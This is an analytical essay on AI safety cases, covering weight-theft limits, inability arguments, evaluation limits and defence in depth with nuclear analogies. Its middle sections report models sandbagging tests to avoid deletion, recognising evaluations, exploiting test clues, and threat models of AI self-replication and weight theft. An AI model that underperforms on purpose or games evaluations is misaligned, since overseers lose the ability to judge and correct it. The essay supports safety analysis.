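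A model's answers may also reveal some of its weights directly. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary paid access to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the table that links words to the model's internal numbers. RAND's experts disagreed on whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

Normal work also gives companies reasons to raise the cap. They may want to train one model across several sites, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may be impossible under their cap, and speculatively suggest sending drives between sites once a day instead. A company in a hurry would probably find it easier to raise the cap. Going from 1 to 10 megabits a second would cut the time needed to steal the compressed model from 46 days to less than five, even though it might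 look like a small technical change.

An attacker can create this pressure on purpose. RAND describes an operation that breaks an important service so that staff, desperate to repair it, connect outside equipment to an isolated network. RAND's SL5 measures would forbid such connections even during a critical failure. Managers will find this rule hard to enforce while customers are waiting for the service to be restored.

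### Starting from the loss

Engineers setting a bandwidth limit start from what the company must not lose and consider who might take it only later, if at all. Two methods from security engineering apply the same idea more widely.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering for power grids and other infrastructure. Engineers choose the few events the organisation most needs to avoid and trace the equipment each one depends on. They then work out how an attacker could cause each event, and change the equipment so that the attack fails or does less damage.

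A waterworks may add a caustic chemical to its supply, and an intruder who controls its computers could order a poisonous dose. The operator can install a smaller pump that delivers a safe dose even at full speed. Even if the engineers imagined only one or two attacks when they chose this pump, it also limits the dose when commands are sent in ways they missed. It doesn't help if the intruder turns the pump off, or if someone pours the chemical in by hand.

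Young and Leveson introduced STPA-Sec in 2013 by extending a method of safety analysis to security. They argue that defenders should start with the behaviour of their own system rather than with threats, which are mostly outside their control. Analysts first list the unacceptable losses and the system states that could lead to them. For each command in the system, they then ask whether harm could follow if the command is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long or stops too soon.

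In many nuclear power stations, a leak in a steam generator can let radioactive water into the steam, and the operators have to close a valve to contain it. A forged sensor reading, a cut cable or an inattentive operator can each result in nobody giving the command to close the valve. Engineers can guard against all three without deciding which is most likely, by adding a separate device that detects radiation in the steam and closes the valve directly. They also have to consider what happens if the device closes the valve by mistake, because the steam carries heat away from the reactor.

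Both methods still require a list, but of losses rather than attacks. This list is shorter and changes less often. A water company, for example, will always need to avoid poisoning people. But neither method protects against a loss that nobody lists. An AI company that listed only the theft of weights could build an excellent enclave for them and still lose its research methods if an employee described them in conversation.

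### Removing the hazard

An older and simpler principle from chemical engineering is to keep less of whatever could do damage. The British engineer Trevor Kletz summed it up in 1978 as "What you don't have, can't leak."

In 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, the plant's majority owner, blamed a saboteur, while others blamed poor maintenance and safety equipment that didn't work. The plant used the chemical as an intermediate in making the pesticide and didn't need to store so much of it. If it had stored one tonne, far less could have escaped, whichever explanation is right.

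The same principle applies to nuclear security. Some research reactors have switched from weapons-usable uranium to fuel that can't be made directly into a bomb. Thieves could still steal the new fuel, but it would be far less useful to them, however many took part.

AI companies can delete spare copies of the weights. RAND warns that thieves may find backups, files left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher forgot. Such copies may be outside the enclave, where the cap doesn't apply. A deleted copy can't be stolen by any method, though the company loses some convenience and perhaps a backup. The company can't delete the last copy if it wants to keep using the model, so that copy still needs a guarded building and a slow link.

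## Arguments that a model is unable to cause the harm

If nobody could do serious harm with a stolen model, a company would have less need for the guarded building and the slow link. An inability argument is meant to show that nobody could. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires such an argument to hold even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) noted that developers at the time largely relied on inability arguments, whether or not they spelled them out.

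Clymer and colleagues give the argument six premises:

1. A red team has identified strategies that users, or the model itself, could use to cause the harm if nothing restricted the model.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, and a model that fails them can't carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at a particular task.
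4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has at these tasks.
5. The model will stay unable to do the tasks while it is in use, even if it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model are.

### What the premises require

The argument starts from a list of attacks. Clymer and colleagues give three in an illustrative table: a terrorist asks a chatbot for instructions for a biological weapon, an AI system earns money online and copies itself until it is rich, and an AI system breaks into its developer's servers to steal a copy of a more powerful model. They accept that red teams will inevitably miss some strategies, which is why they need the sixth premise. It requires the red team to be about as inventive as the attackers, but doesn't require a complete list.

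That is easier to claim, but it needs evidence about who the attackers might be, what resources they have and how badly they want to cause a catastrophe. Officials ask much the same questions when they write a design basis threat. Numbers can also favour the attackers. A red team of 20 people who work 500 hours each puts in 10,000 hours. If a model has 100 million users and one in a million spends 100 hours looking for a way to do harm, those 100 people also put in 10,000 hours. The red team has better access to the model, and many of the malicious users will duplicate each other's work, but only one of them has to think of something the red team missed.

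Developers use proxy tasks because it would be dangerous to test directly whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a set of questions about developing such weapons, with a threshold of 50 per cent. The argument works only if a model that scores below the threshold can't help build one. A general correlation between high scores and dangerous abilities isn't enough, because a model might fail a written test and still be able to give practical help.

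Testers also have to check that the model isn't failing for a trivial reason, such as a badly worded request. Trying to bring out its best performance is called elicitation. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the red team carry out the proxy tasks themselves and fine-tune the model on a record of how they did it. If the model still fails, it probably lacks the ability. They have less confidence in reinforcement learning because it strengthens only behaviour that earns a reward, and the model may never stumble on a successful attempt.

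Fine-tuning can miss abilities too, and Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when it works. The model might be able to do the task by a method the red team didn't demonstrate. The training might go wrong, or the examples might be too few or too similar. A sufficiently advanced model might even resist the training to hide what it can do.

The fifth premise is about time. A model that keeps learning could pick up missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, and anyone can train a model further once its weights are public. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers forecast a model's abilities or keep monitoring them after release. But monitoring helps only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once other people have the weights. So although an inability argument is supposed to hold even for published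 weights, one that relies on monitoring requires the developer to keep the weights secure.

### From a risk model to a test score

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer might argue that a model is unable to cause harm through hacking. Their main claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too vague to test, so they divide it into narrower claims until they reach ones that a test result could support.

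They begin with a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. This person wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a water supply. The developer has to show that the AI model can't raise the data analyst to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

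The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. In each challenge, the player must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system, so a program can mark the answers. To set the thresholds, testers give the challenges to non-experts and apprentices who have only internet search. The AI model then attempts the same challenges, with a person available to prompt it.

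Goemans and colleagues didn't test a real model, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that in one set of 40 challenges, non-experts solve 6, apprentices solve 18, and the model solves 9. If the challenges are a fair sample of this kind of work, the model's true success rate is probably between 12 and 38 per cent, below the apprentices' 45 per cent. The developer can then claim that the model doesn't reach apprentice level at this task. That claim still depends on good elicitation and on the model not sandbagging (failing on purpose).

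The main advantage of this layout is that a critic can say exactly which step is weak. Goemans and colleagues list several possible weaknesses. Evaluators at a company that wants to release a model may choose tasks the model does badly. A state may have a private collection of software flaws that it could use to train the model. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may omit them.

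To save work, Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a major concern elsewhere. This assumption is riskier for AI models than for people, who usually learn the basics first, because an AI model can be excellent at a hard step and still be poor at an easy one.

Attacks that nobody has seen before are a bigger problem. Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into conventional and novel ones, which by definition cover every possible attack, but the proxy tasks cover only the conventional ones. For novel attacks, the developer watches for new methods after release, revises the safety case if one appears, and takes the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could come faster than the response, that companies have strong incentives not to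 withdraw a product, and that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. Bounds are most useful against attacks that nobody has thought of, but for those attacks the template relies on an emergency plan instead of showing that the model is unable to cause the harm.

### When one failure rules out every route

If every route to the harm requires a proxy task, showing that a model can't do that task can rule out attacks the developer hasn't listed. But the developer has to be right that every route requires it, unlike the owner of the bronze statue, who wrongly assumed that every thief would have to lift it whole.

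An inability argument can be much stronger if it rests on a task that every route to the harm requires. Suppose there are 20 workable routes, and a red team has an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one. The red team finds all 20 with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, so a developer who tests a separate task for each listed route will almost certainly leave some routes untested. Testing one task that all 20 routes require removes the need to list them, although someone still has to establish that they all require it.

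It is difficult to find a good bottleneck, meaning a task the system would have to do to cause the harm, because a task that is easy to test is often only one way of doing something. To find out whether an AI system could earn enough money to copy itself across the internet, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. A system that can't do this might still earn money by writing software, or it might steal money. A better bottleneck would be getting hold of computers and running its own weights on them by any means. But to test that, the red team would have to try every means it could think of, so it would again be relying on a list of attacks.

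In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing new biological and chemical weapons, and judges that the model can't functionally replace it. If Anthropic is right about the limiting factor, this argument applies to many ways of developing such weapons. But it applies only to attackers who lack that talent. A state that already employs the right experts doesn't need a model to replace them, and could still use one to speed up the rest of the work.

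Attackers can also use outside tools to get past a bottleneck. A language model that is poor at predicting how a protein behaves can run a specialised program that is good at it. OpenAI allows for this in some of its tests by giving the model specialised biology programs. The program doesn't have to be available already, because an AI agent may be able to rebuild it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, of how well AI agents can rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without refusal training reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks.

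An attacker can also use a second AI model to do what the first can't. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each of two models can do only three. If they fail at different steps, an attacker who uses both can complete all four, even though each developer could truthfully report that its own model can't carry out the attack. "Any realistic setting" therefore has to include settings where the attacker has other companies' models, and a developer can't know what those models will be able to do next year.

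### Whether a test can set an upper limit

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that tests can't establish the upper limit on a model's abilities that an inability argument needs. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much. But a model that fails under one set of conditions might succeed after further training, with better software around it or when used in a new way, and evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have found the approach that gets the best performance from the model.

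Their main evidence is a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, tried to exploit software flaws called buffer overflows, which let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. At first it exploited 5 per cent of them. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, usually called scaffolding, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several attempts. A developer who had set the threshold at 50 per cent would have thought the model was a factor of ten below it, yet the model passed that threshold with better scaffolding alone. These figures are from 2024 and may not be typical, but they show that a first test can greatly underestimate what a model can do.

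Too few attempts can also make a test misleading. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding at an attack on each try. A test of 50 tries would record no successes 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A hacker may be able to afford 1,000 tries, because a run may cost only a few dollars and the hacker can see at once whether it worked. Making 1,000 tries at a biological weapon would be much harder if each try took weeks of laboratory work. Finding no successes in 50 tries is therefore better evidence of inability in biology than in hacking.

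Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse. People can use only the abilities they manage to bring out, so evaluators just need to find at least as much as attackers will. Evaluators have some advantages, such as versions of the model that don't refuse requests. But an attacker who steals the weights gets most of the same advantages, and a state may have better specialists than the evaluators. A model acting on its own is harder still to assess, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to bring out.

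Developers have three main replies, one of which is to leave a safety margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task to see how far it gets. A model that can solve only a simple classroom exercise is much further from being able to carry out a real cyberattack than one that nearly completes the attack, even though both fail the final test.

OpenAI's biology results for Astra give an example of such margins. OpenAI judged whether the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, by using harmless prediction tasks as proxies for the ability to design something dangerous. Most of the tasks used unpublished laboratory results, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. For Astra, the table gives the highest score among the versions OpenAI reported.

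| Task | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package properly | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predict how mutations affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predict how well bat coronaviruses enter various mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A fourth task was to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Lower scores are better on this task, and Astra's best score of 12.58 did not reach the threshold of 9.40.

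Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tasks, but by very different margins. On the first, a simple baseline scores 0.288, and Astra has covered about three quarters of the distance from there to the threshold of 0.60. If the right threshold were 0.50, both models would already be over it. On the second, the score rose by 0.10 from one model to the next, and two more rises of that size would reach the threshold. OpenAI says the thresholds for the last three tasks were difficult to set, and it chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

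The scores are also too imprecise to support an argument based on a narrow margin. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many dangerous requests, so it also tested a version of Astra without that training. On the human protein task this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, although one might expect a model that refuses less to do at least as well. A gap of 0.30, as on the coronavirus task, is less likely to be due to imprecise scores. But GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5 to 71 per cent shows that even a large gap doesn't prove a model is unable to cause the harm.

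The second reply, fine-tuning, is a good answer to the worry that a model is hiding a familiar skill, but a poor one to the worry that it has a skill no human has. Evaluators can train a model on a thousand known software flaws and then see whether it finds similar ones, but they have no examples of a kind of attack that nobody has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart make this objection, and it applies to the novel attacks that Goemans and colleagues also leave untested.

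Developers can also retest a model, and if they do so often enough, they might see weaker warning signs before it becomes dangerous. This assumes that the warning signs come before the dangerous ability and that the gap between the two is longer than the interval between tests. Barnett and Thiergart doubt both assumptions, because one breakthrough in training or scaffolding could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability together.

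OpenAI's experience gives some idea of how long an inability argument can last. It first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, in February 2026. By 7 August, it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. A company that tested once a year could have missed the High stage. OpenAI was already using Astra internally when it reached this conclusion, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. Retesting a model just before release doesn't prevent harm it could cause earlier.

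### Models that recognise a test

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to protect itself. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. OpenAI now reports that Astra can underperform on purpose without detection when testers push it to do so, though this doesn't show that it does so unprompted.

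Even a modest chance of sandbagging weakens the evidence from a failed test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model that has it would fail the test 10 per cent of the time because of poor elicitation, and a model that lacks it would always fail. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 2.4 per cent. Now suppose that a capable model would also fail on purpose 30 per cent of the time without anyone noticing. A failed test would then reduce the chance only to about 8.5 per cent.

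To underperform only in tests, a model has to recognise them, and models now often do. IAPS cites work by AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. It said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The 80 and 96 per cent figures come from different measures, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of increase. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models also rose, from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months.

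A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

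Evidence on at least one newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions included a line stating that the task measured agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 per cent without the line to 53 per cent with it. The work took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

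In its own checks of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, these tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

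Most of these studies measure how well a model behaves rather than what it can do. If a model takes fewer shortcuts in a test, that does not show it is hiding a skill. The relevant measurement for an inability argument would be how much a model's score on a proxy task falls when it thinks a high score would lead to restrictions. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests that testers should worry most about tasks with an obvious purpose, such as a list of questions about biological weapons. Predicting how mutations affect a human protein looks like ordinary medical research, so a model has less reason to hold back.

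It is hard to keep every clue out of a test, though. In one biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to judge which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target. The test was meant to hide the fact that exactly one would, but some intermediate versions of Astra inferred it from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". Guessing with this knowledge scores about 20 per cent, and the threshold was only 30. Here the clue would make a model look more capable than it was, but a model that picks up such clues might also find signs that it is in a test.

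Evaluators can look for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI's tests suggest many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it lists as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and test awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

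### From ruling abilities out to being unable to

Developers have gradually stopped making some of these claims. Until May 2025, Anthropic said it could clearly rule out that its models needed the ASL-3 protections. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. Anthropic decided it could no longer clearly rule out the risk and adopted the protections as a precaution, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

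The decision was narrow, because Anthropic still ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, ASL-4, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, needed ASL-3. But the decision changed what an inconclusive test result meant. When a company adds protections only once it has shown that a model is dangerous, uncertainty delays them, whereas a rule of adding them whenever the company can't show that the model is safe brings them forward. The second rule makes more sense when tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't.

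In February 2026, Anthropic faced the same problem with a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. To avoid relying on the inability claim alone, it published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

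In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that after several days of internal tests and expert assessments it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. It had also used several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of the machine. Because Astra succeeded at these attacks, OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on good elicitation, as a finding that Astra was not Critical would have. AISI's simulated network attacks later supported OpenAI's conclusion.

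OpenAI has also retired the capture-the-flag challenges it used to identify High cybersecurity risk, because its models had become too good for them to be informative. Goemans and colleagues had proposed the same kind of challenge for their template less than two years earlier. Astra also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a harder public test, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Memory may explain some of this score. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI then built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported. A developer can't measure a safety margin with a test that the model already passes in full, so it has to keep finding harder tasks that a dangerous model would still need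 to do.

### Where the argument still works

Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous abilities as strong evidence when a model is weak, but expected them to be of little use when it is very capable. They thought a system able to automate half of a large economy's cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of these abilities, such as making a profit online and using it to run more copies of itself. Inability arguments therefore tend to fail as models become more useful, and developers are trying to make models as useful as they can.

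The inability argument still works for old and small models. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though they find it hard to rule out that better scaffolding could later make even GPT-2 dangerous. The argument is particularly useful for models with published weights, because users can remove the safeguards but can't easily add an ability that is far beyond the model. A developer who plans to publish the weights should therefore want a much larger margin between the model's abilities and those needed to cause harm than a developer who can still withdraw the model.

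For the most capable models, the inability argument now covers only some harms. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. But it thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI's biology results also leave Astra below the Critical threshold. The likely cost of each attempt and the shortage of experts partly support these claims, but the claims depend on thresholds that nobody can check against a real case.

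Anthropic similarly says that Mythos 5.1 remains well below its human researchers and engineers at AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found results consistent with this. Anthropic relies less on a proxy here because it can compare the model with its own staff on the work it is worried about. The comparison is still partly a matter of opinion, and the company has to repeat it for every new model.

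OpenAI can't argue that Astra is unable to cause harm through cyberattacks. Anthropic doesn't rely on inability for the general release of its newest model either. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

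## Defence in depth and the independence of layers

Once a developer accepts that its model could do serious harm, it has to rely on safeguards, and any one of them may fail. The usual response is defence in depth, the use of several layers of safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both adopted the principle by name.

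Someone who relies on layers, unlike someone who relies on a bound, expects each layer to fail occasionally and claims only that they won't all fail at once. That claim depends less on the number of layers than on whether they tend to fail for the same reasons.

### Five levels at a reactor

Nuclear engineers have worked out defence in depth in the most detail. The standard account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the IAEA's advisory group on nuclear safety. It sets out five levels, each of which takes effect if the previous one fails.

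| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults and abnormal operation | Cautious design, high-quality construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal | Control systems and surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment, and staff trained to improvise |
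| 5 | Limit the harm from a release of radiation | Evacuation, shelter and food controls outside the plant |

Good steel and regular inspection make a crack unlikely in a pipe that carries a reactor's cooling water. If a crack opens anyway, instruments register the falling pressure and operators shut the reactor down. If the pipe breaks, emergency pumps flood the core. If the pumps fail, staff can connect a fire engine, and the containment building holds in the radioactive steam. If the building leaks, the authorities move people away.

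The first level prevents trouble, the second mostly detects it, and the later ones increasingly limit the damage. The IAEA puts prevention first because a plant behaves more predictably before something goes wrong than afterwards. It keeps the last two levels because nobody can guarantee that an accident will stay within what the designers planned for.

This arrangement helps against causes that nobody foresaw. The emergency pumps can replace lost water whether the pipe corroded, an earthquake broke it, or a saboteur cut it. They therefore protect the plant even against a sabotage method its designers never imagined, as long as the method causes a loss of water and doesn't also disable the pumps.

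Model weights have no good equivalent of the last level. RAND mentions at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It considers planning for the harm after a theft important, but its study doesn't cover such planning. Most of the work would have to happen outside the company, such as getting software makers to fix the flaws that a stolen model could exploit. A company protecting weights therefore depends more on its early layers than a reactor operator does.

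Ee and colleagues suggest that AI developers could choose layers by function, that is, by the things an organisation must be able to do, such as controlling insiders or responding to incidents. They expect this to provide some resilience against unknown threats, which a catalogue of attackers' techniques can't provide. They admit that this approach makes it hard to judge which threats the layers cover.

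### What independence is worth

Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails. The chance that both fail is then the product of their individual chances. If four independent layers each fail one time in ten, all four fail one time in 10,000.

Independent layers also seem easy to test. To be 95 per cent confident that a single layer fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, testers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. To be equally confident that a layer fails less than once in ten attempts, they would need only 29. The IAEA counts this as an advantage of several independent levels, since each needs only moderate reliability and engineers can measure its failure rate from experience.

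The multiplication is not valid when one cause can defeat several layers, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The owner of the bronze statue relied on its weight, a tracking device in its base, and photographs sent to scrap dealers. A thief with a cutting torch defeats all three by carrying the statue away in pieces, leaving the base behind, and selling pieces that no dealer would recognise.

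The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate the effect. It assumes that a fraction β of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats every layer at once, while the rest are independent. If each of n layers fails with probability p, they all fail together with probability of about

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

With p and β both at one in ten, four layers give 0.01 + 0.09⁴, or just over 1 per cent, which is about a hundred times the figure for independent layers. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which adding layers can't reduce because it doesn't contain n.

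RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The failure rates below are only illustrative, but they show how much the benefit of multiple layers depends on their independence.

| Layers | RAND's level | All layers fail together if independent | If a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SL3 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 |
| 4 | SL4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 |
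| 8 | SL5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 |

On these assumptions, going from four layers to eight improves security by less than 1 per cent. For eight layers to come near 1 in 100 million, no more than about one failure in ten million could have a shared cause. It's hard to see how a company could know that about its own systems, since the layers probably share some administrators, suppliers or chips.

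A different kind of layer helps much more than another copy of an existing one. Suppose the company replaces one of its four layers with one that also fails one time in ten but is not affected by the shared cause. The chance that all four fail drops from about 1 in 99 to about 1 in 930.

The beta-factor model is crude because real causes often defeat some layers but not others, so an extra layer may do more good than the table suggests. The one-tenth figure is also an assumption, and the IAEA lists common-cause effects as difficult to quantify.

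Measuring β takes as much testing as the assumption of independence was supposed to avoid. If four layers each fail one time in ten, their combined failure rate can be near 1 in 10,000 only if shared causes account for no more than about one in a thousand of a layer's failures. To be 95 per cent confident of that, testers would need to see about 3,000 failures, none of them from a shared cause. That would take about 30,000 attempts, the same number needed to test the whole defence directly.

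In practice, engineers have to argue that layers are independent based on how they were built. The IAEA recommends physically separating them to protect against hazards such as fire. It also recommends diversity, meaning equipment that works in different ways, to protect against mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Where independence isn't feasible, as with the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, it asks for extra margins, careful choice of materials and regular inspection.

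### Eleven of twelve generators

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut all six power lines into the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, one was out of service for maintenance and the other 12 started, according to the IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011). The first of several tsunami waves arrived about 46 minutes after the earthquake. The plant's defences could withstand waves of up to 5.7 metres, but these were more than 14 metres high, and 11 of the 12 generators stopped working.

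If each generator had failed independently with a probability of one in ten, the chance of losing at least 11 would have been about one in nine billion.

Nine of the 12 generators relied on sea water for cooling, and the tsunami disabled all nine. The other three were air-cooled, in an attempt at diversity, but two of them failed because the switchgear that carried their power was in a flooded basement. The third, at Unit 6, survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Its switchgear also stayed dry enough to work. By the next morning, staff had connected it to Unit 5 too. Both reactors were already shut down for inspection, and neither suffered the severe damage that followed at Units 1 to 3.

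The same disaster damaged the other levels of defence. Water flooded the batteries at Units 1 and 2, so operators there lost their instruments and worked by torchlight. The sea destroyed the pumps that carried the reactors' heat away. The emergency procedures required readable control panels, so staff improvised with car batteries and with fire engines, which had to use roads full of debris. An explosion at Unit 3 then disabled a valve that operators needed at Unit 2.

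Even the fifth level was impaired. The emergency centre about five kilometres from the plant was never fully staffed, because the earthquake had damaged the transport system and the roads were congested. Only its satellite connection still worked, and on 14 March radiation forced everybody to leave.

These layers all depended on the assumption that the ground around the reactors would stay dry. The site was originally 30 to 35 metres above the sea. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that the operator, TEPCO, removed more than 20 metres of soil and rock over a large area and built Units 1 to 4 at a height of 10 metres. It did this mainly because of the cost of supplying cooling water, and historical records of tsunamis in the area seemed to show that this height was safe. No Japanese rule required TEPCO to reassess the tsunami hazard as knowledge improved. Newer calculations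 had cast doubt on whether the site would stay dry, but they were still under review when the tsunami struck.

The real wave exceeded the 5.7 metre bound. Layers are supposed to help when a bound is wrong, but here most of them depended on that same bound. The IAEA's mission also pointed out that flooding has "cliff edge effects". Water does no damage to a room until it rises above the doorstep, but then it can destroy every piece of electrical equipment inside.

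Three other nuclear plants on the same coast give some idea of how much a surviving layer helps. *Discussion on Station Blackout* (Okamoto, 2012) reports that the waves at all four plants were higher than the designers had assumed.

| Plant | Wave height | Power after the tsunami | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, Units 1 to 4 | 14 m | None except batteries at Unit 3 | Severe core damage at Units 1 to 3 |
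| Fukushima Daini | 7 m, reaching 14 m on land | One outside line, some generators | Safe shutdown, though operators had to restore cooling |
| Onagawa | 13 m | One outside line, some generators | Safe shutdown |
| Tokai Daini | 6 m | Two of three generators | Safe shutdown |

Fukushima Daini is the most useful comparison because it also lost most of its means of removing heat. Its operators still had electricity, so they could see what was happening inside the reactors and follow prepared procedures. That gave them about three days to repair the cooling system. The comparison is imperfect because the plants differed in height and the water didn't reach them equally. Onagawa, for example, stayed about a metre above the tsunami. Still, the comparison suggests that exceeding the design limit leads to disaster mainly when no independent layer of defence is left.

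Engineers can look for shared causes of failure before an accident, but doing so again relies on a list. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes a method that checks the five levels against a specified set of challenges and the mechanisms behind them. A shared cause missing from the set could still go unnoticed, but such a set is easier to complete than a list of attacks, as is the list of exits behind a bandwidth limit.

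### When somebody looks for the shared cause

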